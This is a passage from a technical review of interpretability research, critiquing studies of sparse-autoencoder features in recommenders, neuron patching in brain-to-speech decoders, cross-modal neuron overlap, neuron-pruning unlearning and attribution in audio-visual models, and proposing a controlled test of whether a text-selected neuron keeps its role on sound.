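The choice of features clearly matters for films and beers. For restaurants, PopSteer's advantage over random features is small, and at the higher threshold of 1.5, random features did slightly better on both measures. This contradicts the paper's statement that PopSteer was consistently superior.

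The loss of accuracy was moderate. In this comparison, the researchers allowed a drop of at most 10% in nDCG, which measures how near the top of the list the user's actual next choice appears. They also compared PopSteer with five existing methods, most of which reorder the finished list. At similar accuracy, PopSteer spread its recommendations more widely for films and beers. For restaurants, two of the other methods achieved more fairness but lost more accuracy. Mild steering with PopSteer raised accuracy there by about 2.5%. Suppressing the features for popular items reduced accuracy sooner than amplifying those for obscure ones.

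The random-feature control is better than many in this field because its changes match PopSteer's in size, measured in standard deviations. It may still be too weak. After steering, the autoencoder keeps only its few dozen most active features, so raising a feature far below the cutoff has no effect. If this happens more often with random features, the control changes the user's representation less than PopSteer does.

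A separate test partly avoids this problem by comparing two selected groups of features. Lowering the popularity features by one standard deviation made recommendations more even in all three datasets, while lowering the features for obscure items made them less even.

### Genres and decades from viewing habits

In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) looked for a wider range of concepts in films and music. Their simplest recommender gives every user and every item a vector, then multiplies the two vectors to predict how well the user and item match. A second version replaces the multiplication with a small neural network.

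Their units are also autoencoder features, but there are only 22 for film vectors of 20 numbers and 70 for music vectors of 100 numbers. The music autoencoder has fewer features than the vectors have numbers, which is unusual for a sparse autoencoder.

As with the robot models, a nearly perfect reconstruction can still change the output, so Arviv and colleagues also trained their autoencoder to preserve the recommender's predictions. For a sample $S$ of pairs of a user $u$ and an item $i$, they penalised the difference between the original prediction $\hat{y}$ and the prediction $\tilde{y}$ from the rebuilt vectors:

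$$L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(u,i)\in S}\left(\hat{y}_{ui} - \tilde{y}_{ui}\right)^2$$

Without this term, the lists of top 30 recommendations changed considerably. With too much weight on it, the features became harder to interpret.

The researchers labelled features by giving the language model GPT-4.5 the items that activated each one most and asking for a common theme. They checked the labels against the dataset's genre records. In the simplest film recommender, all of the top 50 films for both the "comedy" and "horror" features belonged to the labelled genre. The share was 94% for "1990s action" but only 52% for "crime" and 48% for "animation". Another feature responded to popularity, and its top 50 films ranked on average among the most popular 6.3%.

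So a recommender can learn something close to genre from viewing habits alone, presumably because people who watch one horror film tend to watch others. It's less clear how much the autoencoder adds. Each film vector has 20 numbers and the autoencoder has only 22 features, so the researchers could easily have reported the same percentages for the original numbers, but they don't. Common genres such as drama would also score fairly well by chance.

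The test of control over the recommendations was to raise one feature in Bob Dylan's vector. This moved him into the top 30 for people who mainly listen to metal, contemporary pop or electronic music. In a model that multiplies two vectors, however, moving an artist's vector towards a group of listeners always raises the artist in their lists. The result confirms that the feature points towards those listeners, but it doesn't show that the recommender depends on the feature.

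### Checking labels against known answers

Random baselines also matter because good scores alone don't show that training has found the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders whose feature directions could move only slightly from random starting values. On several standard measures, they did about as well as fully trained ones.

In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) created purchase histories for invented shoppers whose habits were known. They defined 75 habits, such as "dog lover", gave each of 100,000 shoppers between two and six of them, and had a language model write the histories. They then trained SASRec on these histories and an autoencoder on SASRec's user vectors. The autoencoder had a closely matching feature for 73 of the 75 habits (97%), whereas standard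 clustering found 52% of them.

This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, but the test suits the method because each invented shopper is a mixture of a few separate habits, the structure a sparse autoencoder is designed to find. Real people may not be like that. On real data, Kozaczuk and colleagues left out the comparison with nearly random autoencoders.

The researchers used two other controls on real film data. A language model had named the features after reading the titles that the most active users had watched, so a search for "horror fans" might succeed just by matching titles. The researchers therefore searched for groups by age, gender and occupation, which no earlier step had used. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the search scored 0.58 to 0.60, while a method based on the titles alone scored 0.54. This suggests that the features carry a little information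 about these traits.

To control for how much people watch, Kozaczuk and colleagues also compared the users who activated each feature most with others who had watched about as many films. If the two groups' films didn't differ in genre or era, they replaced the language model's label for the feature with "heavy-watcher".

Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, labelled features with tags that users had written, such as "love story". They passed an imaginary user who had watched only one film through the recommender, recorded which features became active, and matched these with the film's tags. In one type of recommender, boosting the feature that best represented a tag moved recommendations towards it. This failed completely in another type, because the same features ranked highest for many different tags.

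### Speaking, miming and imagining a sentence

Brain-to-speech decoders turn electrical activity in the brain into sound. Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, and Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders*, studied such a decoder with recordings from one person who had electrodes implanted in the brain. The person produced 100 Mandarin sentences twice in each of three modes:

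- Vocalised speech is speaking aloud.
- Mimed speech is moving the mouth without making a sound.
- Imagined speech is imagining speaking without moving.

The decoder passes the recording through a convolutional layer with 64 channels, which picks out short patterns in the signal. A recurrent network then combines information over longer periods and outputs 512 numbers per time step. A final layer turns these into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each sound frequency is at each moment. "Neuron" here means one of the 64 channels or 512 recurrent outputs in the artificial network, not a cell in the brain.

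The neuron experiments use activation patching, with two recordings of the same sentence as the pair of inputs. While a decoder trained on mimed speech processes the mimed recording, the researchers replace one neuron's activity at every time step with the activity it has when the same decoder processes the spoken recording. If $y$ is the true spectrogram, $\hat{y}$ the normal prediction and $\hat{y}^{(i)}$ the prediction with neuron $i$ replaced, the neuron's score is

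$$\Delta_i = \text{corr}(\hat{y}^{(i)}, y) - \text{corr}(\hat{y}, y)$$

A positive score means that activity from speaking aloud helps the decoder reconstruct the mimed sentence. Computing the score requires a true output for comparison, but no vocabulary.

Maghsoudi and Mishra also replaced whole layers. When they replaced a layer's activity for imagined sentences with its activity for vocalised speech, the correlation reached 0.954. They concluded that the modes differ mainly because of the decoder's internal organisation, not the quality of the brain signal. But this decoder is a simple chain, so replacing everything at one layer removes any influence of the imagined recording and gives exactly the output for the vocalised one. The result therefore can't separate the two explanations. The correlation should also match the paper's baseline for vocalised speech, which is only 0.752, so the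 two figures must come from different decoders or different sentences.

### Single neurons and small groups

Replacing the activity of one neuron at a time avoids this problem. In the September study, Maghsoudi and colleagues found average effects of around 0.0001, and no neuron stood out. When they replaced activity for mimed speech with activity for vocalised speech, 94% of the recurrent neurons had a positive effect, but each effect was tiny.

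They then ranked the neurons from most to least helpful and replaced larger and larger groups. For mimed and imagined speech, decoding improved at first and then got worse. Vocalised speech was the most useful source, but activity from the other two modes didn't improve decoding of vocalised speech. The researchers concluded that small groups of neurons account for the transfer.

The shape of these curves is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding neurons in order from most helpful to most harmful will produce a rise and then a fall even if every neuron acts independently. The researchers also seem to have ranked the neurons and tested the groups on the same sentences, which would exaggerate the early gains.

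In a better-controlled experiment from the February study, Maghsoudi and Mishra kept the activity of 16 selected convolutional channels from the matching spoken sentence and filled the other channels with activity from a different sentence. The correlation with the true spectrogram was 0.67, compared with 0.56 when they kept a random block of 16 channels. Both versions keep the same number of channels from the matching sentence, so the difference comes from which channels they keep.

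### Overlap in the two layers

To find out whether different sources rely on the same neurons, Maghsoudi and colleagues identified the neuron that helped most for each sentence. They ranked neurons by how often they helped most, then compared the rankings for two sources with the same target. With mimed speech as the target, for example, they compared the ranking when the replacement came from vocalised speech with the ranking when it came from imagined speech.

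Chance overlap matters far more here than in a language model with half a million neurons. Two random sets of 20 neurons have an expected Jaccard overlap of about 0.19 in a layer of 64 neurons and 0.02 in a layer of 512. In the convolutional layer, the overlap was at or below chance for all three targets. In the recurrent layer, it was about five to eight times chance and settled at 0.3 to 0.4 as the lists grew. For mimed speech, it reached about 0.8 with the shortest lists.

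The convolutional result may be partly an artefact. The February study lists up to 120 different winning neurons in that layer, which has only 64, probably because it counted neurons separately for several decoders trained on different parts of the data. If the September lists mix decoders in the same way, random draws from 64 neurons set the chance level too high, which could push the measured overlap below it. In the recurrent layer, the same mistake would make the overlap look closer to chance than it is.

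The high recurrent overlap may also come from noise. If a neuron's activity during mimed speech is mostly noise, replacing it with almost anything may help, and the neuron will then be on both lists even if the sources share no useful information. Mimed speech was the hardest mode to decode and had the highest overlap, as expected if noise is the cause. Replacing a neuron's activity with its average, or with activity from a different sentence, would show how much of the effect comes from removing noise. Both studies use one person and one type of decoder, so results may differ for other people and decoders.

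### Meanings without a vocabulary, and fair controls

The studies use quite different substitutes for word labels:

| Study | Where a unit's meaning comes from | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmadov and Mansoury | Invented users with extreme tastes | Same changes to random features |
| Arviv and colleagues | Theme of the top films or artists | Genre records |
| Spišák and colleagues | Tags written by users | Whether steering favours tagged films |
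| Kozaczuk and colleagues | Histories of the most active users | Known habits, equally heavy viewers |
| Maghsoudi and colleagues | Effect of swapping speech modes | Random sets of neurons |

Most of the recommender labels are still words, but people or language models write them using titles and tags that the recommender never saw. These labels describe the items and users that activate a feature, whereas a label read from a value vector describes what a neuron promotes. The brain-to-speech studies assign neurons a role in transfer but don't identify what they represent. A neuron might help spoken activity substitute for mimed activity, for example, without anyone knowing which sound or mouth movement it represents.

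Measurable properties of a brain recording could provide labels for a model's internal activity. EEG, for example, measures the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tests the internal activity of three models against 63 properties of this signal, including the strength of different frequencies and the relations between channels. Behaviour could also provide labels. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) adds a sparse autoencoder to a model that predicts running speed and pupil position from recordings of mouse brains.

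Changing such a property to see how the features respond can mislead, as Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) show in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*. They removed alpha waves (8 to 12 Hz) from EEG recordings and measured the change in how often autoencoder features were active. As a control, they removed an equally wide band at 30 to 34 Hz. Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, removing alpha had 7.33 times as much effect on average.

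But EEG signals are much stronger at low frequencies, so removing alpha also changes the recording far more. When the researchers removed only part of the alpha band, so that both edits distorted each recording equally, the average ratio fell to 1.42, and in eight of the 27 combinations it was no longer above 1. On unedited recordings, the features that had responded most to the removal of alpha had an average correlation of only −0.07 with alpha strength, so it would be misleading to call most of them "alpha features".

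The same problem could affect the speech decoders. A neuron whose activity differs greatly between speaking and miming changes more when the researchers swap it, so it has a better chance of winning. The comparison with random sets of neurons doesn't correct for this. A closer control would compare each winning neuron with others whose activity changes by the same amount.

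## What differing neuron roles mean for interpreting and editing multimodal models

A text model and a vision-language model shared 74.5% of the units selected for reasoning. In one audio model, sounds and written descriptions of the same attribute shared about 12%, and in text models, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9%. Each study counted something different, so these figures don't show that a word problem has far more in common with a geometry figure inside a model than with another word problem.

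### Three overlap figures on three scales

| | 74.5% | About 12% | 12.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Cui and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
| Comparison | A text model on word problems, a vision-language model on geometry | Sound and text in DeSTA2.5-Audio | Two text tasks in one model |
| Unit | Row or column of an attention or feed-forward matrix | Feed-forward neuron | Feed-forward neuron |
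| Selection rule | Removal changes the layer's output on every input | Activation rises most for one label | Activation change has the largest estimated effect on the answer |
| Set size | About 5,400 and 5,600 | 100 or 200 | 1,311 to 2,523 |
| Chance overlap | At most about 24% | 0.01% to 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Overlap of mismatched pairs | Not measured | 5% to 9% | 3.0% |
| Text in the non-text input | Question and written solution, both scored | Question, not scored | All inputs are text |

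Much of the 74.5% probably comes from a selection rule that favours always-active units, and from the written text that both models processed.

The other two figures are almost equal in absolute terms but differ relative to their baselines. Text tasks from the same domain overlapped 4.3 times as much as tasks from different domains. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, matching labels overlapped only 1.3 to 2.8 times as much as mismatched ones. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because anger and sadness are closer in meaning than arithmetic and grammar, which raises the audio baseline.

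As with the emotion neurons for voices and faces, an overlap should also be compared with a ceiling, the agreement that two samples of the same thing would reach. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measured this ceiling using directions in a speech model's internal state rather than neurons. The study computed a direction for each emotion from half of its ten speakers and compared it with directions from the other half. The two "angry" directions had a cosine similarity of 0.65, which is the relevant maximum, and "angry" and "surprise" reached 0.60. When all directions came from the same ten speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from the shared voices.

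Even an overlap well above chance doesn't guarantee a shared function. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble those of people with different kinds of aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. The sets for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared 517 heads over 13 comparisons, about three times the 165 expected by chance. Sets found on two different tasks also shared heads, but removing a set found on one task rarely produced the intended kind of impairment on the other.

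### What a text label leaves open

A neuron may be labelled "dog" because of the texts that activate it or because of its value vector. Neither shows that the neuron matters when the model processes a photograph or a recording, so the accurate label is "dog, on text" until someone tests the neuron on pictures or sound.

Differences in neuron roles matter most when people rely on a neuron's label. Suppose a developer uses written examples to find neurons for hate speech, then monitors those neurons to catch abusive content. If a hateful picture activates other neurons, the monitor will miss it, and the developer won't be able to tell from the monitor's good results on text.

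### Deleting a person from a model

The same problem arises in editing, where it is easier to measure. A developer may need to remove someone's personal details from a trained model, and retraining is expensive. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 500 invented people, each with a portrait and written facts such as a job and education. The researchers trained models on all the profiles, then tried to remove 5%, 10% or 15% of them. Half of the test questions included the portrait, and the rest were text only.

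Standard unlearning methods retrain the model to do badly on the unwanted profiles. Retraining on inputs with portraits made the model forget more on questions with a portrait than on text-only questions. Fu and colleagues describe a similar failure when updating facts. After an edit made with a name and a picture together, the model often went back to the old fact when given only one of them.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to different neurons being active for different inputs. That fits the very small overlap that Fu and colleagues found between the neurons for a name and those for a picture. But the model could also store the facts once and reach them by two routes. If the edit only stops the model from recognising the face, it can still give the person's job when asked about them by name.

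Their own method, MANU, scores neurons in both the image encoder and the backbone, then sets the weights of the highest-scoring ones to zero. One of its four measures compares a neuron's average activation size $Z$ on inputs with and without a picture:

$$I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{|Z_{\text{picture}} - Z_{\text{text}}|}{Z_{\text{picture}} + Z_{\text{text}}}$$

On the first measure, a neuron whose activation averages 3 with a picture and 1 without scores 0.5. Two other measures make the same comparison using how often the neuron is active and its squared activations. The fourth measures how much its activations vary. MANU adds the four scores, then divides the total for the profiles to forget by the total for the profiles to keep.

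This is a strange way to find knowledge shared by the two kinds of input. A neuron that responds equally to a person's portrait and written name may be the best one to remove, but it scores zero on the first three measures, so only the fourth can select it.

The results are still better than those of the standard methods. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B when 10% of the profiles had to go, averaged over questions with and without portraits:

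| Method | Profiles to forget | Profiles to keep | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| Training against the unwanted profiles | 43.9% | 41.9% | 42.6% |
| The same, while training on the others | 41.6% | 43.7% | 40.9% |
| MANU, 2% of neurons | 38.4% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| MANU, 5% of neurons | 37.8% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| MANU, 10% of neurons | 34.8% | 34.2% | 43.1% |

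Removing 2% of neurons lowered accuracy by 10.8 points on the profiles to forget and by only 1.8 on those to keep. Removing 10% lowered it by 14.3 and 12.5 points, so the method was barely selective at that level. In a second model, Idefics2-8B, removing 2% lowered accuracy from 54% to about 37% on the profiles to forget and from 48% to about 43% on those to keep.

Liu and colleagues also report that MANU made models forget roughly equally well with and without portraits, which was the main aim. It's less certain that their choice of neurons was responsible, because they compared MANU with other kinds of unlearning but not with removing a random 2% of neurons, or 2% selected using text alone. The results also don't include a model that never saw the unwanted profiles, so it's hard to tell whether 38.4% means the knowledge is gone. They call the work preliminary and have not yet tested whether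 deliberate attacks could recover the deleted facts.

An edit aimed at one modality can also damage abilities in another. Yu and Ananiadou, in *Locate-then-Merge*, note that training a language model on images often makes it worse at language. To limit this loss, they keep the weight changes in neurons that changed a lot, which they think are probably the ones for vision, and shrink the changes in the others. Edits to generated pictures should also be checked for their effects on both pictures and text. *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* turned drawings of dogs into drawings of cats by changing value vectors, but did not measure what the model then wrote about dogs.

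### Training only some neurons

Choosing neurons can also be a way to add an ability. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MNAFT*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to translate text that appears in pictures, such as a Chinese product label. This task is a useful case because it presents language as an image. Before training, the model translated much better when it received the words as text than as an image. On a set of photographs with German text, it scored 63.2 when given the text and 28.4 when given the picture. These scores are from METEOR, which compares a translation with a reference on a scale from 0 to 100.

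The method scores each neuron by the size of its activation multiplied by the gradient of the translation error, then picks the most relevant layers in the image encoder and the backbone. It classes neurons whose scores vary a lot between tasks as language-specific, and those with stable scores as general. Training then updates only the general neurons and the ones specific to the target language pair.

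The average METEOR score over six translation tasks rose from 44.0 to 70.0, compared with 60.2 after ordinary training of all weights. The average on BLEU, a stricter measure of matching phrases, rose from 29.5 to 49.5, compared with 44.6 after ordinary training. On one German task, however, a common method that trains small added matrices did slightly better on BLEU (38.4 compared with 38.0). For English to German, the trained model still did worse from pictures (54.7 on METEOR) than the untrained model did from text (63.6).

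Training different parts of the model gave very different results. On the Chinese product pictures, METEOR was 75.1 with the full method, 58.7 with training limited to the backbone's layers, and 57.3 with training limited to the image encoder's. Selecting neurons only in the text-trained backbone would therefore probably have missed much of the gain. Training only the language-specific neurons gave 61.7, and training only the general ones gave 51.8.

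Two problems limit these results as evidence about neuron roles. The six tasks come from four datasets, so a neuron "specific to Chinese" may instead respond to product photographs. Also, none of these variants trained a random set of neurons of the same size. That might have worked too, since updating fewer weights can prevent overfitting.

Li and colleagues also scored the neurons on the same 100 examples per task that they used for the final test. The gradient of the translation error depends on the correct translations, so the test answers influenced which neurons they trained. They argue that this is harmless because scoring changes no weights. The effect may be small, but none of the competing methods had this advantage, and scoring on separate examples would have removed it.

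### Tracing a word to the picture, the sound or the prompt

When a model describes a video and writes "baby", the word may come from the picture, a cry on the soundtrack, the prompt or the words already written. A neuron study that ignores this can credit a neuron with processing sound when the model was really relying on text. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, offer a way to check. Their method, MALT, starts at a word's logit and works backwards through the layers, holding the attention weights fixed. In gated blocks, it halves the gradient as RelP does. It assigns credit to the positions from which attention took information, and adds these up by source:

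$$\text{logit} = C_{\text{video}} + C_{\text{audio}} + C_{\text{prompt}} + C_{\text{written}} + C_{\text{other}}$$

The last term covers everything without a source of its own, such as fixed constants in the attention blocks. The sum differed from the true logit by an average of 0.041 over 74,771 tokens.

In tests of MALT on nine models describing 300 videos, video contributed more than audio overall in every model, but audio mattered more for words that describe a sound ("crying") than for words that name its source ("baby"). In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, for example, audio supplied 8% of the logit for sound words and 5% for source words, while video supplied 21% and 33%. More than half of the logit fell under "other", so the method often leaves a large part of the answer without a source.

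A better test of the method came from swapping soundtracks between 25 pairs of clips, so that each clip showed one event and played the sound of another. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, words for the event on screen got 7.50 logit units from video and 0.14 from audio. Words for the event on the soundtrack got 0.09 from video and 5.04 from audio. The same reversal occurred in all six models whose outputs mentioned the soundtrack event often enough to analyse.

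MALT and ablation sometimes disagree because one input can compensate when another is removed, which any ablation study needs to account for. When the researchers replaced the soundtrack with silence in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, audio's contribution to words naming a source fell by 0.66, but video's rose by 0.69, so the logit hardly moved. Someone who looked only at the output would have concluded that the model had not used the sound. For this model, audio's contribution and the effect of removing audio had the same sign for only 48% of words. Agreement rose to 95% when the researchers also counted the effect of removing audio after the video was gone.

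Replacing audio with silence isn't always neutral. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, it raised the average logit of the words the model had originally written. Replacing a neuron's activation with zero may not be neutral either.

MALT could show which source's contribution changes when a researcher ablates a neuron. If ablating a "dog" neuron while the model processes a recording of barking mainly lowers the contribution of the sound, that is evidence that the neuron helps process sound. If it mainly lowers the contribution of the words already written, the neuron may only help the model continue its own sentence. The result would not be conclusive, because MALT credits the position from which attention drew the information, and a written word can carry information that the model originally took from the sound.

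### Neurons, features or directions

Some researchers would object that neurons are the wrong thing to compare. A neuron can take part in several concepts, so deleting it may remove more than intended. On this view, autoencoder features or directions in the residual stream should transfer better. The three-dimensional representation of gripper position in a robot model supports this, as does the transfer of mathematical training to diagrams even though no neurons were selected.

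Arora and colleagues defend neurons as a unit of analysis. They picked circuits for subject-verb agreement using 300 sentence pairs per task and tested them on 40 others. When they scored units with integrated gradients, the circuits still needed somewhat fewer autoencoder features than neurons. With RelP, the difference disappeared. RelP helped the features only slightly or not at all, so part of their earlier advantage seems to have come from scoring neurons poorly. The researchers also argue that neurons might be a natural unit because the block applies its non-linear function to each one separately. The neurons are therefore the axes along which the block computes, unlike the dimensions of its output.

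Research on sound also gives some support for this. Lin and colleagues ablated the neurons shared by sound and text, and separately ablated the same number of neurons that responded most specifically to the sound. The two ablations did about equal damage, although between 37% and 74% of the shared neurons ranked below every neuron in the other set on that measure. Selecting neurons for agreement with text therefore identified important ones that a ranking by sound alone would have missed.

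Using directions instead of neurons doesn't remove the need for a test, because a direction's label can be just as misleading as a neuron's. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, the "happy" direction from one half of the speakers was almost as close to the other half's "surprise" (0.59) as to its "happy" (0.60). For "sad", the nearest other emotion was 0.58 further away than "sad" itself. The size of this gap between an emotion and its nearest alternative separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it missed.

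The evidence for neurons is better than their reputation suggests, but it doesn't settle which unit transfers best. Arora and colleagues worked only with text, and Lin and colleagues compared neurons with whole vectors, not with features. A direct comparison would select neurons and features on text, then intervene on both while the model processes sound. It would also need to run the autoencoder on sound without any intervention, to check the reconstruction. Until someone makes that comparison, neurons are a reasonable choice for editing, since each corresponds to particular weights that one can change. For quantities such as position, a subspace makes more sense.

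### A test for one concept

Testing whether a "dog" neuron keeps its role when the model hears a dog would take four steps:

1. Write pairs of descriptions that differ in one detail, such as "It barked at the postman" and "It mewed at the postman", without naming the animal. Collect recordings of the same animals, and follow both kinds of input with the same multiple-choice question, so that the right answer is the same word.
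2. Select neurons by attribution patching on the descriptions alone, and fix their number before using any recordings. Then ablate them on new descriptions to confirm that they matter on text.
3. Play recordings of barking and ablate the same neurons, replacing their activations with their averages on recordings of other animals.
4. Play recordings of cats and change the neurons' activations by the difference between their averages on the dog and cat descriptions. Count how often the answer becomes "dog".

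The scores in the second step should come from the words of the description. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token, where many of the highest-scoring ones may only help to choose the answer. For the same reason, the interventions in the last two steps should cover only the sound tokens.

Fixing the number of neurons early also matters. Lin and colleagues, whose experiments come closest to this design, chose the size of each group for steering from ablation results on the test recordings. They point out that this didn't directly optimise the steering result and that the random groups were the same size, but choosing the size on text would remove the doubt about using the test recordings.

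Random neurons used as a control should come from the same layers as the selected neurons, and the ablation should change their activations by as much. Ablating neurons selected on descriptions of cows should have little effect on answers about dogs. Testing the model on unrelated tasks, such as naming a speaker's emotion or answering written questions, would show whether the ablation has damaged the model in general.

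The last comparison is with neurons selected directly on the recordings, which gives an estimate of the largest effect to expect. If $D$ is the drop in accuracy on barking after ablating a set of neurons, then

$$T = \frac{D_{\text{text}} - D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{sound}} - D_{\text{random}}}$$

measures how much of the effect carries over. If accuracy falls by 13 points with the neurons selected on text, 22 with those selected on sound and 2 with random ones, $T$ is 11/20, or 0.55.

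Assuming that the neurons matter on text and the controls behave as expected, the results would mean the following:

| Ablation on barking | Steering on cats | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | "Dog" becomes more common | The neurons have a similar role for sound |
| Accuracy falls | No change | The model uses the neurons for barking, but not in the way that text predicts |
| No change | "Dog" becomes more common | The neurons can change the answer, but the model doesn't depend on them for barking |
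| No change | No change | No evidence that the role carries over |

If ablation has no effect, other neurons may have compensated, as video did when the audio was silent in the captioning experiment. Ablating the text-selected and sound-selected neurons together would help detect this. If that causes a much larger drop than ablating the sound-selected neurons alone, the text-selected ones were probably acting as a backup.
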